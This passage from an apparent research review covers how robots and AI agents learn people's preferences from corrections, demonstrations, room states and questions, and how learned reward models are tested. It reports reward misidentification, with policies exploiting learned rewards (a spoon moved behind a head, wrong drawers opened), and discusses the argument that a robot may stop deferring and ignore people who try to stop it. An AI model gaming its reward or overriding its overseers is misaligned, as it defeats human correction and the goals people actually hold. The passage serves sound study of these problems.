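In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. Using the words only to select features barely reduced the error, to 0.100. A version that updated the weights from the words alone did about as well as QuickLAP, at 0.043, although its language model's input still included what the push had changed. In a driving simulation with a traffic cone and a puddle, the errors were 0.59 with pushes alone, 0.30 with words used only to select features, and 0.08 with QuickLAP.

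A pilot study with 12 expert users of a robot arm gave similar results. The physical correction mattered more for the 15 non-experts who corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel. Their average error was 0.46 with QuickLAP, 0.57 with the words-only version and 0.58 with steering alone. These participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. One person said "coin" instead of "cone", and the model interpreted this correctly because there was a cone in the scene. Another said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the words kept the robot from learning the wrong thing from the steering.

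The non-experts ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives and found it more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, though not significantly easier to use. Recording and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds. QuickLAP can establish that the person meant the laptop, not the edge, but its features are fixed in advance, so it doesn't determine whether "laptop" should include the phone.

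### Is the model's guess the person's reason?

These methods all rely on a language model to guess what a person meant, but their tests give little evidence of how often it correctly guesses an ordinary person's own reason for a correction. The researchers chose the preferences, mostly ones that nearly anyone would recognise, such as keeping coffee off electronics. Participants in the FLEX and QuickLAP studies saw the desired behaviour and tried to teach it.

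Amin and colleagues checked the inferred purposes directly by measuring how similar their wording was to that of the intended purposes. The inferred purposes scored higher than generic statements such as "the human prefers to move objects". This is a weak test, because "keep drinks away from laptops" and "keep drinks away from electronics" are worded similarly, but only the second applies to the phone. GIFT also instructs the model to describe categories rather than particular objects, which steers it away from "this laptop" even when that is the right answer. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's level of generality can vary unpredictably and that GIFT cannot abstain when unsure.

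FLEX's developers say that its common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study, a model that always guessed the most common rule about utensils or stoves would have been wrong about roughly half of the people. A model that relies on common sense is especially likely to misread someone who pushes a cup away to get elbow room, because "protect the laptop from a spill" is such a plausible reason.

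Language models can miss more than the reason behind a correction. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* by Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), a person watched a robot fail and wrote one sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". With these corrections, the robot recovered from 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks. When GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote the same kind of correction, the robot recovered from none, even after up to ten attempts. The model seemed to lack the person's sense of how far to move and when, which is a different problem from misunderstanding the reason for a correction. The researchers wrote the human corrections themselves and tried only one simple way of prompting the model.

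In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person shows why a robot's movement is wrong by changing the scene. The robot's movement stays fixed, and the person moves virtual objects until the movement becomes acceptable. If they move only a laptop, its original position must be what made the movement unacceptable.

In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. None of the reward models could distinguish the two objects using corrections to the robot's path. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one model learned a rule close to the right one, while others avoided too wide an area. Editing the scene this way could also help show how broadly a rule applies. For example, a person could swap the laptop for a phone and show whether the movement was still acceptable. So far the researchers have made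 all the edits themselves, but they plan to study how other people would use the method.

### When a broad rule does more harm

A rule that is too narrow fails to protect something the person cares about, while one that is too broad makes the robot avoid things it should do. Let q be the probability that the person holds the broad rule. Applying it is better on average when

q > (cost of applying it wrongly) / (cost of applying it wrongly + cost of wrongly ignoring it).

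Suppose the robot is choosing whether to put coffee beside a phone, and q is the probability that the rule applies there. If the robot wrongly avoids the phone, the person has to stretch a little, a loss of 1. If it wrongly ignores the rule, coffee may ruin the phone, an average loss of 19. The robot should keep the coffee away if q is above 5%.

Suppose someone needs a glass of water to take their medicine, which comes in a paper packet. If the robot followed the rule to keep drinks away from anything water would damage, it would put the glass out of reach. If the harm of doing that is 4 and the harm of risking a wet packet is 1, the robot should follow the rule only if q is above 80%. If q is 50% in both cases, it should keep the coffee away from the phone but leave the water beside the medicine.

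Mistakes in broad rules can also go unnoticed. If a robot never puts coffee near a phone, the person has no chance to show that they wouldn't mind. A robot with a narrow rule will sooner or later put the coffee there, and the person can correct it if they do mind. This favours starting with narrow rules when mistakes are minor and reversible, but not when the first one could destroy a phone.

A correction that helps some attempts can harm others if a robot applies it to all of them. When Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction on all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed five of the nine failures but ruined eight of the 41 successes.

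Language models often apply a user's feedback and preferences too broadly. *RLVF* (2024) reported that models learned to follow spoken-style feedback even on prompts where it wasn't relevant. In *BenchPreS* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave models a stored user profile and asked them to write formal messages, for example to a bank or a tax agent. A preference for bold text might suit such a message, but one for jokes would not. Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the suitable preferences and 86.5% of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 applied 87.3% and 41.0%, respectively.

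These models date from late 2025, and a simple instruction removed much of the problem. When Yoon and colleagues told the models to use only preferences that suited the task, Gemini's use of unsuitable ones fell to 12.8% and GPT's to 21.5%, while their use of suitable ones hardly changed. A robot's designer could include a similar instruction, but the model would still have to judge which preferences suit the occasion. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, so greater capability alone may not help.

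### Letting the person see the rule and reject it

Seeing a robot behave well in one scene doesn't tell a person which rule it is following, as with the phone that overlapped the laptop. After the push, the robot could display the rule it inferred, such as "keep open drinks away from electronics", along with narrower and broader alternatives. GIFT already produces three possible motives, and a designer could show these to the person instead of passing them to the next language model.

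People may agree to a sensible-sounding rule without thinking through what it implies, so the display should include examples. Someone who approves the rule about electronics might reconsider if they learn that the robot would no longer put their coffee on an electric mug warmer.

The robot could also use the scenes in the first table as questions. It could first ask whether to keep coffee away from a phone. If the person says yes, asking about the letter would show whether the rule covers only electronics or anything water would damage. If they say no, asking about the pot of pens would show whether the rule is about this laptop or about space. Two answers are enough to choose among the four rules if the person's real reason is one of them. The person should also be able to answer "none of these" and explain.

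Several recent systems put learned preferences into words. *From Weights to Words* (2026) turns a model's inferences into plain statements that people can affirm, remove or edit, and tests this on choices about moral dilemmas and films. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model talks to the user of a home robot and writes a numbered list of rules. The language model's instructions give "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example of a good rule. Such a rule is easy to read and reject, but someone who said they wanted a cold drink on a hot afternoon may not want the rule applied in winter.

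A rule should therefore record when it applies. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents. When a user corrects the agent, the system stores the requested behaviour with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and bases the rule on the user's own words. If the meaning or scope is unclear, the rule stays inactive. Later remarks can revise a rule, but the system removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it. For the cup, an entry might cover open drinks near electronics, make an exception for the mug warmer, and quote "not next to my laptop".

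The agent also has to follow the rules it stores. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 preference checks drawn from one programmer's past corrections. The models satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no rules, 55.0% with the rules written out in the prompt, and 70.1% when the rules had explicit conditions and a separate checker tested the results. So even a person who has approved the rule about drinks should check where the robot puts the cup.

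## Before any feedback: general knowledge, past behaviour or a question

A robot new to a home has no corrections or approved rules to go on. When the person at the laptop first asks for the cup, the robot can rely on general knowledge about people, look for evidence of what this person has done before, or ask a question. Each source suits a different kind of gap in the instruction.

| What the robot doesn't know | Best source | Why |
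|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep the cup upright | General knowledge | Nearly everyone wants the same thing |
| Which hand the person drinks with | Past behaviour | It differs between people but rarely changes |
| Whether a child is in the chair, if the cameras can't see it | A question | It can change at any moment, and the person knows |

### What general knowledge settles

Language models learn from text written by a huge number of people, so they learn what most people want much better than how one person's wants differ.

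Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, measured the difference with a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and updated their results in 2026 with newer models. In one test, GPT-5.5 received only an instruction and a description of the scene, and had to pick the user's preference from a list. It was right 82% of the time about where things go and how to handle them, as in "store perishables in the fridge", but only 19% of the time about the order of tasks, as in cleaning surfaces before putting anything on them.

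Placement has strong conventions, whereas people do chores in many different orders. Even for placement, convention doesn't settle the choice between two sensible options, such as keeping eggs in the fridge or in the pantry. The 82% may also overstate the model's ability, because it chose from a list and could use the scene to rule out some of the entries. A robot in use won't be given a list that includes a user's personal reasons, such as wanting something kept away from their laptop because they ruined the last one.

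### What three demonstrations add

In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, the model receives three demonstrations of the user's past behaviour, then a new scene and an instruction that doesn't mention the preference. Their benchmark has 290 preferences: 75 about details of a single action (such as filling a glass halfway), 135 about placement and handling, and 80 about order. The main experiments use the last two groups.

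The demonstrations have no labels, and each one may show several habits at once. In one example, the user puts oranges, apples and a strawberry on the bed, a DVD and a pen on the table, and a textbook on the bookshelf. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. The small model Llama 3 8B put all three on the bed, while GPT-4.1 moved only the fruit, as the user wanted.

The researchers compared plans the model made directly from the demonstrations, after stating the user's preference itself, and after they told it the correct preference. They counted how many steps somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 steps for placement and handling, and 36 for order.

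| Model and type of preference | Plans directly | States the preference first | Receives the correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement and handling | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, order | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement and handling | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

In the first row, the error almost disappears once GPT-5.5 has the correct preference, so it can make the plan. It also understood the instruction, since every language model tested satisfied the literal instruction over 95% of the time. The difficulty is working out what the user wants and applying it to the plan. Stating the preference first removes about three-fifths of the avoidable error. For preferences about order, planning is also hard, since nearly ten errors remain even when the model has the correct preference.

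Trying to infer a preference may matter more than writing it down. When Xu and colleagues told Gemini to infer the preference silently and output only the plan, its error on placement and handling was 4.56, almost as low as when it wrote the preference out. Writing it out helped more with order, where the silent version scored 15.73.

The demonstrations helped most where general knowledge was weakest. With them, GPT-5.5 identified 78% of preferences about order, up from 19%, and 92% of those about placement and handling, up from 82%. But GPT-5.5 was reading accurate written logs of what the user did. Gemini had to watch video, as a household robot would, and identified 52% of preferences about order and 63% of those about placement and handling. Its accuracy on order had been 68% when the demonstrations took place in the same room as the new task, which suggests that some of what it learned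 was about the room.

These results cover only plans written as lists of steps. A robot still has to turn the plan into movement, and the policies tested on LIBERO-PeRM mostly failed to follow the preferences about motion and skill stated in their prompts. The simulated users followed their rules exactly. The researchers also supplied three relevant demonstrations, whereas a robot in a home would have to find them among months of recordings.

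### Reading the room

A robot that has never seen a person do anything can still infer some of their preferences from the state of their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. Alice doesn't mention the vase, but it is still intact after she has been walking around the room for some time, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

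Their algorithm considers different preferences Alice might have and simulates how she would have acted under each. The probability of the room's present state is

P(state | preferences) = sum of P(past | preferences) over every past that ends in that state.

It then chooses the preferences that make the present state most probable. Keeping a vase intact in the middle of a room takes some effort, so an intact vase is evidence of a preference. Dust on the vase is almost no evidence of what Alice wants, because it would settle there anyway.

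The researchers tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. It avoided the vase and also did things nobody had requested. When it saw a basket of apples near some trees, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing, so the algorithm used the other battery to keep the train going. Two simpler methods that only penalised the robot for changing things left the apples on the trees and failed a version of the train task in which the instruction didn't mention the train.

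The cup robot could use the person's used mugs in this way. Suppose it finds one on the table, within reach and clear of the edges. About half of the spots that meet those two conditions are more than 15 cm from the laptop. A person who didn't care about the laptop would therefore leave a mug that far away about half the time, while a person who did care always would. If the robot starts with a 50% belief that the person cares, finding one mug more than 15 cm from the laptop raises it to 67%, and finding three, left on separate occasions, raises it to 89%.

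The mugs are evidence only if the laptop was there when the person put them down. Shah and colleagues' algorithm failed in a similar case. The vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, so she had never had a reason to avoid it. The robot therefore learned nothing about the vase and walked through it.

A room can also reflect what people put up with. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a robot that learns from Alice's messy room will find no sign that she values tidiness, even if she has just asked it to tidy up. They simply added the inferred reward to the reward for the instruction, but thought a robot should ideally notice such conflicts and ask Alice.

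Their algorithm needed hand-written features and a complete model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned versions. Its agents could reproduce a movement skill in a physics simulator from a single state, which is still much simpler than inferring what people want from the state of their kitchen.

### When a question is worth the interruption

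Neither old mugs nor general knowledge will reveal who is in the chair right now. Take the robot whose cameras can't see it, with the same values as before: a cup at B is worth 1 if there is no child and −5 if there is, and a cup at A is worth 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that no child is present. Suppose a question costs the person 0.1 in lost attention and the answer is always right. The robot's options are then worth

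- B: p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5
- A: 1 − p
- asking, then choosing the better spot: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Asking beats A when p is above 0.1 and beats B when p is below 5.9/6, or about 0.98, so the robot should ask whenever p is between those two values. It should therefore ask even when it is 95% sure that no child is there. At p = 0.8, the better choice without asking is A, worth 0.2, so asking gains 0.7.

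The range depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly choosing A loses a, wrongly choosing B loses b, and a question costs c, the robot should ask when p lies between

c/a and 1 − c/b.

In the example, a is 1 and b is 6. The range shrinks as the mistakes become cheaper:

| Situation | Loss from wrongly choosing A | Loss from wrongly choosing B | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee | 1 | 6 | 0.10 and 0.98 |
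| Lukewarm coffee | 1 | 2 | 0.10 and 0.95 |
| Water | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.80 |
| Water, and the adult doesn't mind reaching | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.80 |
| Empty cup | 0.15 | 0.15 | Never |

The range also shrinks when the question is more annoying. If the person is on a call and the penalty for interrupting is 0.5, the robot should ask about hot coffee only when p is between 0.50 and 0.92. If the penalty is above about 0.86, it should never ask.

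People sometimes answer without looking up. If the answer is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not a child is there, the range for hot coffee becomes 0.32 to 0.97. The lower limit moves more because A is already a good choice for a robot that thinks a child is likely, and a careless "no, go ahead" could lead it to choose something else.

The same arithmetic shows when a default is good enough. Suppose one person in ten is left-handed, and putting the cup on the wrong side loses 1. Guessing "right-handed" then loses 0.1 on average, the same as asking a question, so for a single cup it makes no difference whether the robot asks. Over a hundred cups, a robot that never learned the person's handedness would lose 10 on average, while one that asked once would lose only 0.1. A question about a lasting preference can therefore be worthwhile even when the immediate mistake is small. But the robot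 has to find out about the child again each time.

### Working out how unsure the robot is

The calculation needs a probability, and a language model's stated confidence may be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential method for dealing with this problem. A language model proposes up to four next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence. The robot keeps every option above a cutoff. If only one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

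The cutoff comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The researchers collected 400 example situations with known right answers and recorded the model's confidence in the right answer for each. For a target success rate of 85%, they set the cutoff so that the right answer passes in slightly more than 85% of the examples. If new situations resemble the examples, the right answer should be among the robot's options about as often. This works even if the model's confidence is unreliable, although the robot will have to ask more often with a worse model.

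Suppose the cutoff is 0.2, and the model gives 0.5 to the right of the laptop, 0.3 to the left and 0.1 to the far corner. Right and left both pass, so the robot asks "left or right?" Ren and colleagues tested similar requests in simulation, such as putting a block next to a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind.

With KnowNo, a real robot arm sorting toy food by partly hidden preferences completed 74% of tasks, against a target of 75%, and asked for help at 58% of steps. Without help, it completed 38%. A method without the calibration had to ask at 72% of steps to do about as well. The guarantee assumes that people answer faithfully, the model has a correct description of the objects, and the robot can carry out its plan.

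KnowNo controls how often the robot fails but doesn't account for how much each failure matters. If the model gives B a confidence of 0.9 and A 0.1, only B passes the cutoff of 0.2, and the robot puts the coffee there without asking. Under the earlier calculation, the robot should ask, because a one-in-ten chance of scalding a child is too high.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, builds the costs into the decision. A robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and the instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. Derner sets the loss for each combination:

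| Robot's choice | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks the choice with the lowest average loss. Suppose it gives an instruction an 85% chance of being clear and a 15% chance of being ambiguous. The average loss is 0.75 for executing and 0.85 for asking, so it executes. If 5 of those 15 percentage points move to "unsafe", the average loss is 1.5 for executing and 0.95 for asking, so it asks, even though the instruction still has an 85% chance of being clear. An operator could get fewer questions by doubling the losses for asking, without retraining anything.

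To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY asks a language model ten times to classify the instruction, and once to rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky the instruction is. It then combines the answers and ratings using a formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. The ratings were essential because agreement among the answers was a poor guide to how sure the robot should be. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model and its settings.

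On 441 new household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the same models simply chose an action and 0.57 when their prompt listed the losses. The loss was lower partly because CATWAY was more cautious. It asked questions about 29% of the instructions, compared with 23% for the simple prompt, and executed only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92%. Its advantage was smaller in two new robot settings outside the household, where it was significantly better than the prompt with the losses for only two of the six combinations of model and setting. Derner tested small models on decisions about written instructions, with no robot acting on them.

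A robot can also use experience to adjust how readily it asks. *PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop robot that scores every possible placement and asks for a demonstration when several separate spots score about equally well. The user sets the share of would-be failures the robot should catch by asking, and the robot adjusts its threshold for asking based on which earlier questions proved necessary. The robot also trains on each demonstration, so it should need to ask less about similar scenes later.

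In simulation, after 1,500 demonstrations, this robot succeeded 78% of the time with objects in new colours, compared with 17% for a robot that had received all its demonstrations in advance. This somewhat overstates the benefit of asking, because only the first robot had seen the new colours in training. With familiar colours, the success rates were 80% and 63%.

### Agents that don't notice what is missing

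An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took database and programming tasks and removed three to five essential details from each or made them unclear. A simulated colleague would supply a detail only if the agent asked about it. The table shows the results for database tasks, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

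| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |

An agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. When they had to ask, none of the models, which date from early 2026, solved more than 10% of the programming tasks. Training seems to help. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about the missing details, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another agent trained to judge the value of a question. It asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases across vague and clear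 instructions.

How much clarification helps depends on what was unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that it would raise task completion by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8 when the context is unclear. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help more. In *LHAW* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro got the largest gain per question of any model on any of the benchmarks, although it asked questions in only 18% of attempts.

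The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested this by giving agents the missing information at different points in 84 task variants. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through, while information about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. But agents can't ask about everything at the start, because many gaps show up only once they look around. When Trinh and colleagues stopped Claude from inspecting the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

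The cup robot could sensibly look first, then ask about anything that affects the whole job, and leave other questions until later. It should find out who the coffee is for before filling an open cup, because a travel mug might be better if a toddler is present. It can wait until it reaches the table to ask whether the cup goes on the left or right, and by then it may have seen which hand the person uses.

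A person who uses several agents has limited attention to divide among them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that can search for missing information, do other work or join a queue of questions for the same person. Giving an agent more work that it can do without an answer can make it ask sooner, presumably because it loses less time by waiting. This helps the agent but lengthens the queue. In a home with several robots, the penalty for asking should therefore rise with the number of questions already waiting.

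### Assistance games

The choice between A, B and a question is a small *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal. Because both do better when the robot knows the goal, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a separate reward for asking questions.

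Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, contrast this with training chatbots to give single replies that people rate highly, which they say discourages clarifying questions. Assistance games had previously been practical only for toy problems with around ten possible goals. In their Minecraft version, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plans, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Placing or removing a block scores +1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and -1 if it takes it further away.

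An assistant trained with a standard learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, and uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated person, its assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method. The simulated person took 158 actions, down from about 200.

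Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant could not ask questions in words and learned by watching. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other blocks at that height.

One objection is that the robot may eventually stop deferring to people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI. Once a robot has learned all it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to keep consulting them. If it has reached the wrong conclusion by then, it will pursue the wrong goal and may ignore anyone who tries to stop it. The cup robot behaves this way on a small scale, because it stops asking once p passes 0.98, whether or not its estimate is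 accurate.

Defenders reply that a robot that has learned what people want should sometimes overrule them, as a parent does when a toddler screams for the hot coffee. They add that when a mistake would do great harm, even a slight doubt makes further learning worthwhile, so a well-designed robot would not stop early. But this works only if the true goal is among the possibilities the robot considers and its assumptions about how people behave are roughly right. The second condition is hard to guarantee because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone can't confirm those assumptions. The first fails if, for example, the robot considers only whether a child is present. It could become certain that there isn't one, put the coffee at B, and never ask about the cat asleep beside the laptop.

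## Testing whether the learned measure is right

A learned measure of success can be wrong about something nobody considered, like the cat beside the laptop, and still agree with people about every attempt they happened to judge. The designer therefore has to test it on situations that played no part in its training, and test it again once a policy is trying to score highly. A sensible order is:

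1. Hold out whole people and places, not just some of their attempts.
2. Build pairs of scenes that differ in one fact, and check that only relevant facts change the scores.
3. Train the policy against the reward model while people judge its fresh attempts.
4. Stop when the score rises and human approval does not.

### Holding out people and places

Suppose 20 people have each compared 50 pairs of placements in their own kitchens. If the designer sets aside five comparisons from each person, the training data will still include every person, table and laptop in the test. The model could do well by memorising that one household keeps cups on the left. Setting aside all the comparisons from four people and their kitchens shows how well the model works for people it wasn't trained on. If the model is meant to adapt to individuals, the designer can first give it ten answers from each of the four,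 then test it on each person's other 40.

Testing a learned measure on only one type of robot can hide its errors on others. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to watch a video of a robot's attempt and rate the result from 1 to 5. One version was trained on natural failures from a single robot platform, but only successes from the others. Its average error on new recordings from that platform was 0.80, about the same as the full version's 0.81. Across the whole test set, which covered 14 types of robot, its error was 1.45, compared with 0.85 for the full version.

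### What 34 out of 40 can support

Suppose the designer shows people 40 held-out scenes, one comparison in each, and the model agrees with them on 34. That is 85%, but another 40 scenes would probably give a different figure. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.85, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the result is 82% plus or minus 11 points, or roughly 71% to 93%.

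Matching people on 34 scenes is good evidence that the model has learned something, since coin tosses would do at least that well only about four times in a million, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two models. A model that matched people on 30 scenes would have an interval of 60% to 86%, which overlaps a lot with the first model's interval. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 200 scenes.

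The formula also assumes that the scenes are independent. If four people supplied ten each, a model that misunderstands one of them may get several of that person's scenes wrong. With m scenes per person and a correlation of ρ between the model's errors on the same person's scenes, n scenes are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.2, the 40 scenes are worth about 14, and the interval widens to 60% to 96%.

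On the other hand, 85% may be close to the best possible result. With the weights used earlier, the person at the laptop chooses B over D 88% of the time, so even a perfect model would agree with them on only 88% of those comparisons. In the robot-video study where all three annotators agreed on 78.5% of pairs, two annotators agreed on about 86% on average. The designer can find this limit by asking a second person to judge the same 40 scenes.

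The percentage also doesn't show which six scenes the model got wrong. If six of the 40 had a toddler in the chair and the model put hot coffee at B in all of them, it would still score 85%. Testers need to score dangerous scenes separately and include many of them. A model that makes no mistakes in ten scenes with a toddler could still have a true error rate of 26%. Testers would need 59 such scenes without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

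### Changing one fact at a time

Held-out scenes can contain the same coincidences as the training data. Suppose that in every recording from one family, the coffee is in a red cup when the toddler is there and in a white one otherwise. The model could learn to move the coffee away from the child, or to move red cups to the far corner.

| Scene | What the adult wants | Model that learned "child" | Model that learned "red cup" |
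|---|---|---|---|
| No child, white cup | B | B | B |
| Child, red cup | A | A | A |
| No child, red cup | B | B | A |
| Child, white cup | A | A | B |

The family's recordings contain only the combinations in the top two rows, so both models would get all of them right. The designer has to create the combinations in the other two rows.

The test should check the gap between the scores for B and A in each scene, since adding the same amount to both would not change where the robot puts the cup. With the values used earlier, B should score 1 higher than A when there is no child and 6 lower when there is one. Changing the cup's colour should barely change either gap.

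*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test in simulation. The robot was supposed to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. The reward model ranked 98% of similar held-out pairs correctly, but only 54% when the researchers swapped the colours. A version that used camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually chose the wrong cube.

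The researchers addressed this by attaching a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". The method represents the attempt and the reason as vectors, then splits the attempt's vector into a part that points along the reason's vector and a remainder. Training pushes the model to explain the preference using the first part and not the remainder. The researchers also added a second task, in which the larger cube was always blue. Accuracy on picking with swapped colours was then 82% with reasons and 60% without. It was 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason.

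The benefit of reasons varied between tasks. In training on four tasks at once, reasons lowered accuracy on pulling the larger cube from 91% to 86%. A computer generated all the reasons, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when people give vague or mistaken ones. In the cup example, the designer could also simply collect some comparisons with a white cup while the toddler is there.

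*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws other useful contrasts from 1,117 videos of real robots. It compares movements that achieved their effect with movements that didn't, correct destinations with wrong ones, and results that lasted with ones later undone. A designer could test the cup model with an attempt in which the robot sets the cup down at B and then knocks it over with its elbow.

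### Training against the score

Even a large and varied test may not include anything like the behaviour a policy will discover. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using more than 52,000 computer-generated comparisons. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

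| Task | Agreement on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the rewards were at fault, not the training. In nearly all the feeding recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the person's face. The model had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The policy could therefore score even higher by moving the spoon behind the person's head, a case the held-out comparisons hardly covered.

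This is another reason for people to keep judging new attempts, as they did for DeepMind's team. But a rising success rate alone doesn't show that the learned measure is right. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Success rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the correct drawer, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts only 1.6.

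The same thing happened on a real robot. Wrong-drawer attempts rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. Success also increased in both cases.

Robometer actually gave successful attempts a slightly higher average score than wrong-drawer ones, 0.64 against 0.61. But the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most of them achieved very little. Designers usually penalise a policy for straying from its initial behaviour, and the ideal result of such training has a simple form. It multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by

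e^(score/β),

then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, any kind of attempt that scores above the average of the attempts it can replace becomes more common, whether or not people like it.

Suppose the untrained cup robot finishes at B in 20% of attempts and at D in 15%. In the other 65%, it never puts the cup down, and each of those attempts scores 0.1. The table shows the percentage of attempts that end at B and D as training gets stronger, for two reward models.

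| 1/β | B, if B scores 0.9 and D 0.8 | D | B, if B scores 0.8 and D 0.9 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 44 | 27 | 37 | 34 |
| 5 | 66 | 30 | 43 | 53 |
| 20 | 91 | 9 | 15 | 85 |

The model that scores B at 0.9 ranks every good attempt above every bad one, so it would do perfectly on a held-out test. Even so, training on its scores first doubles the share of cups beside the laptop and then reduces it. When training uses the other model, the average score climbs from 0.36 to 0.88, while the success rate rises to 43% and then falls to 15%.

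Luo and colleagues use this reasoning as a check before training. The designer runs the initial policy, sorts its attempts into kinds and scores them. A harmful kind that scores higher than the attempts it can replace is a warning. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its predictions were right in all nine studies where they tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

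They also found a repair for policies trained in simulation. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction hadn't named back to its starting position, rendered the images again and rescored them, so opening the wrong drawer received a low score. On the real robot, wrong-drawer attempts fell to 10.8%, and the success rate stayed about the same. This repair wouldn't help with a cup at D, because the robot has moved only the cup, which the instruction names. The designer would need more comparisons between D and the other spots.

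### When to stop

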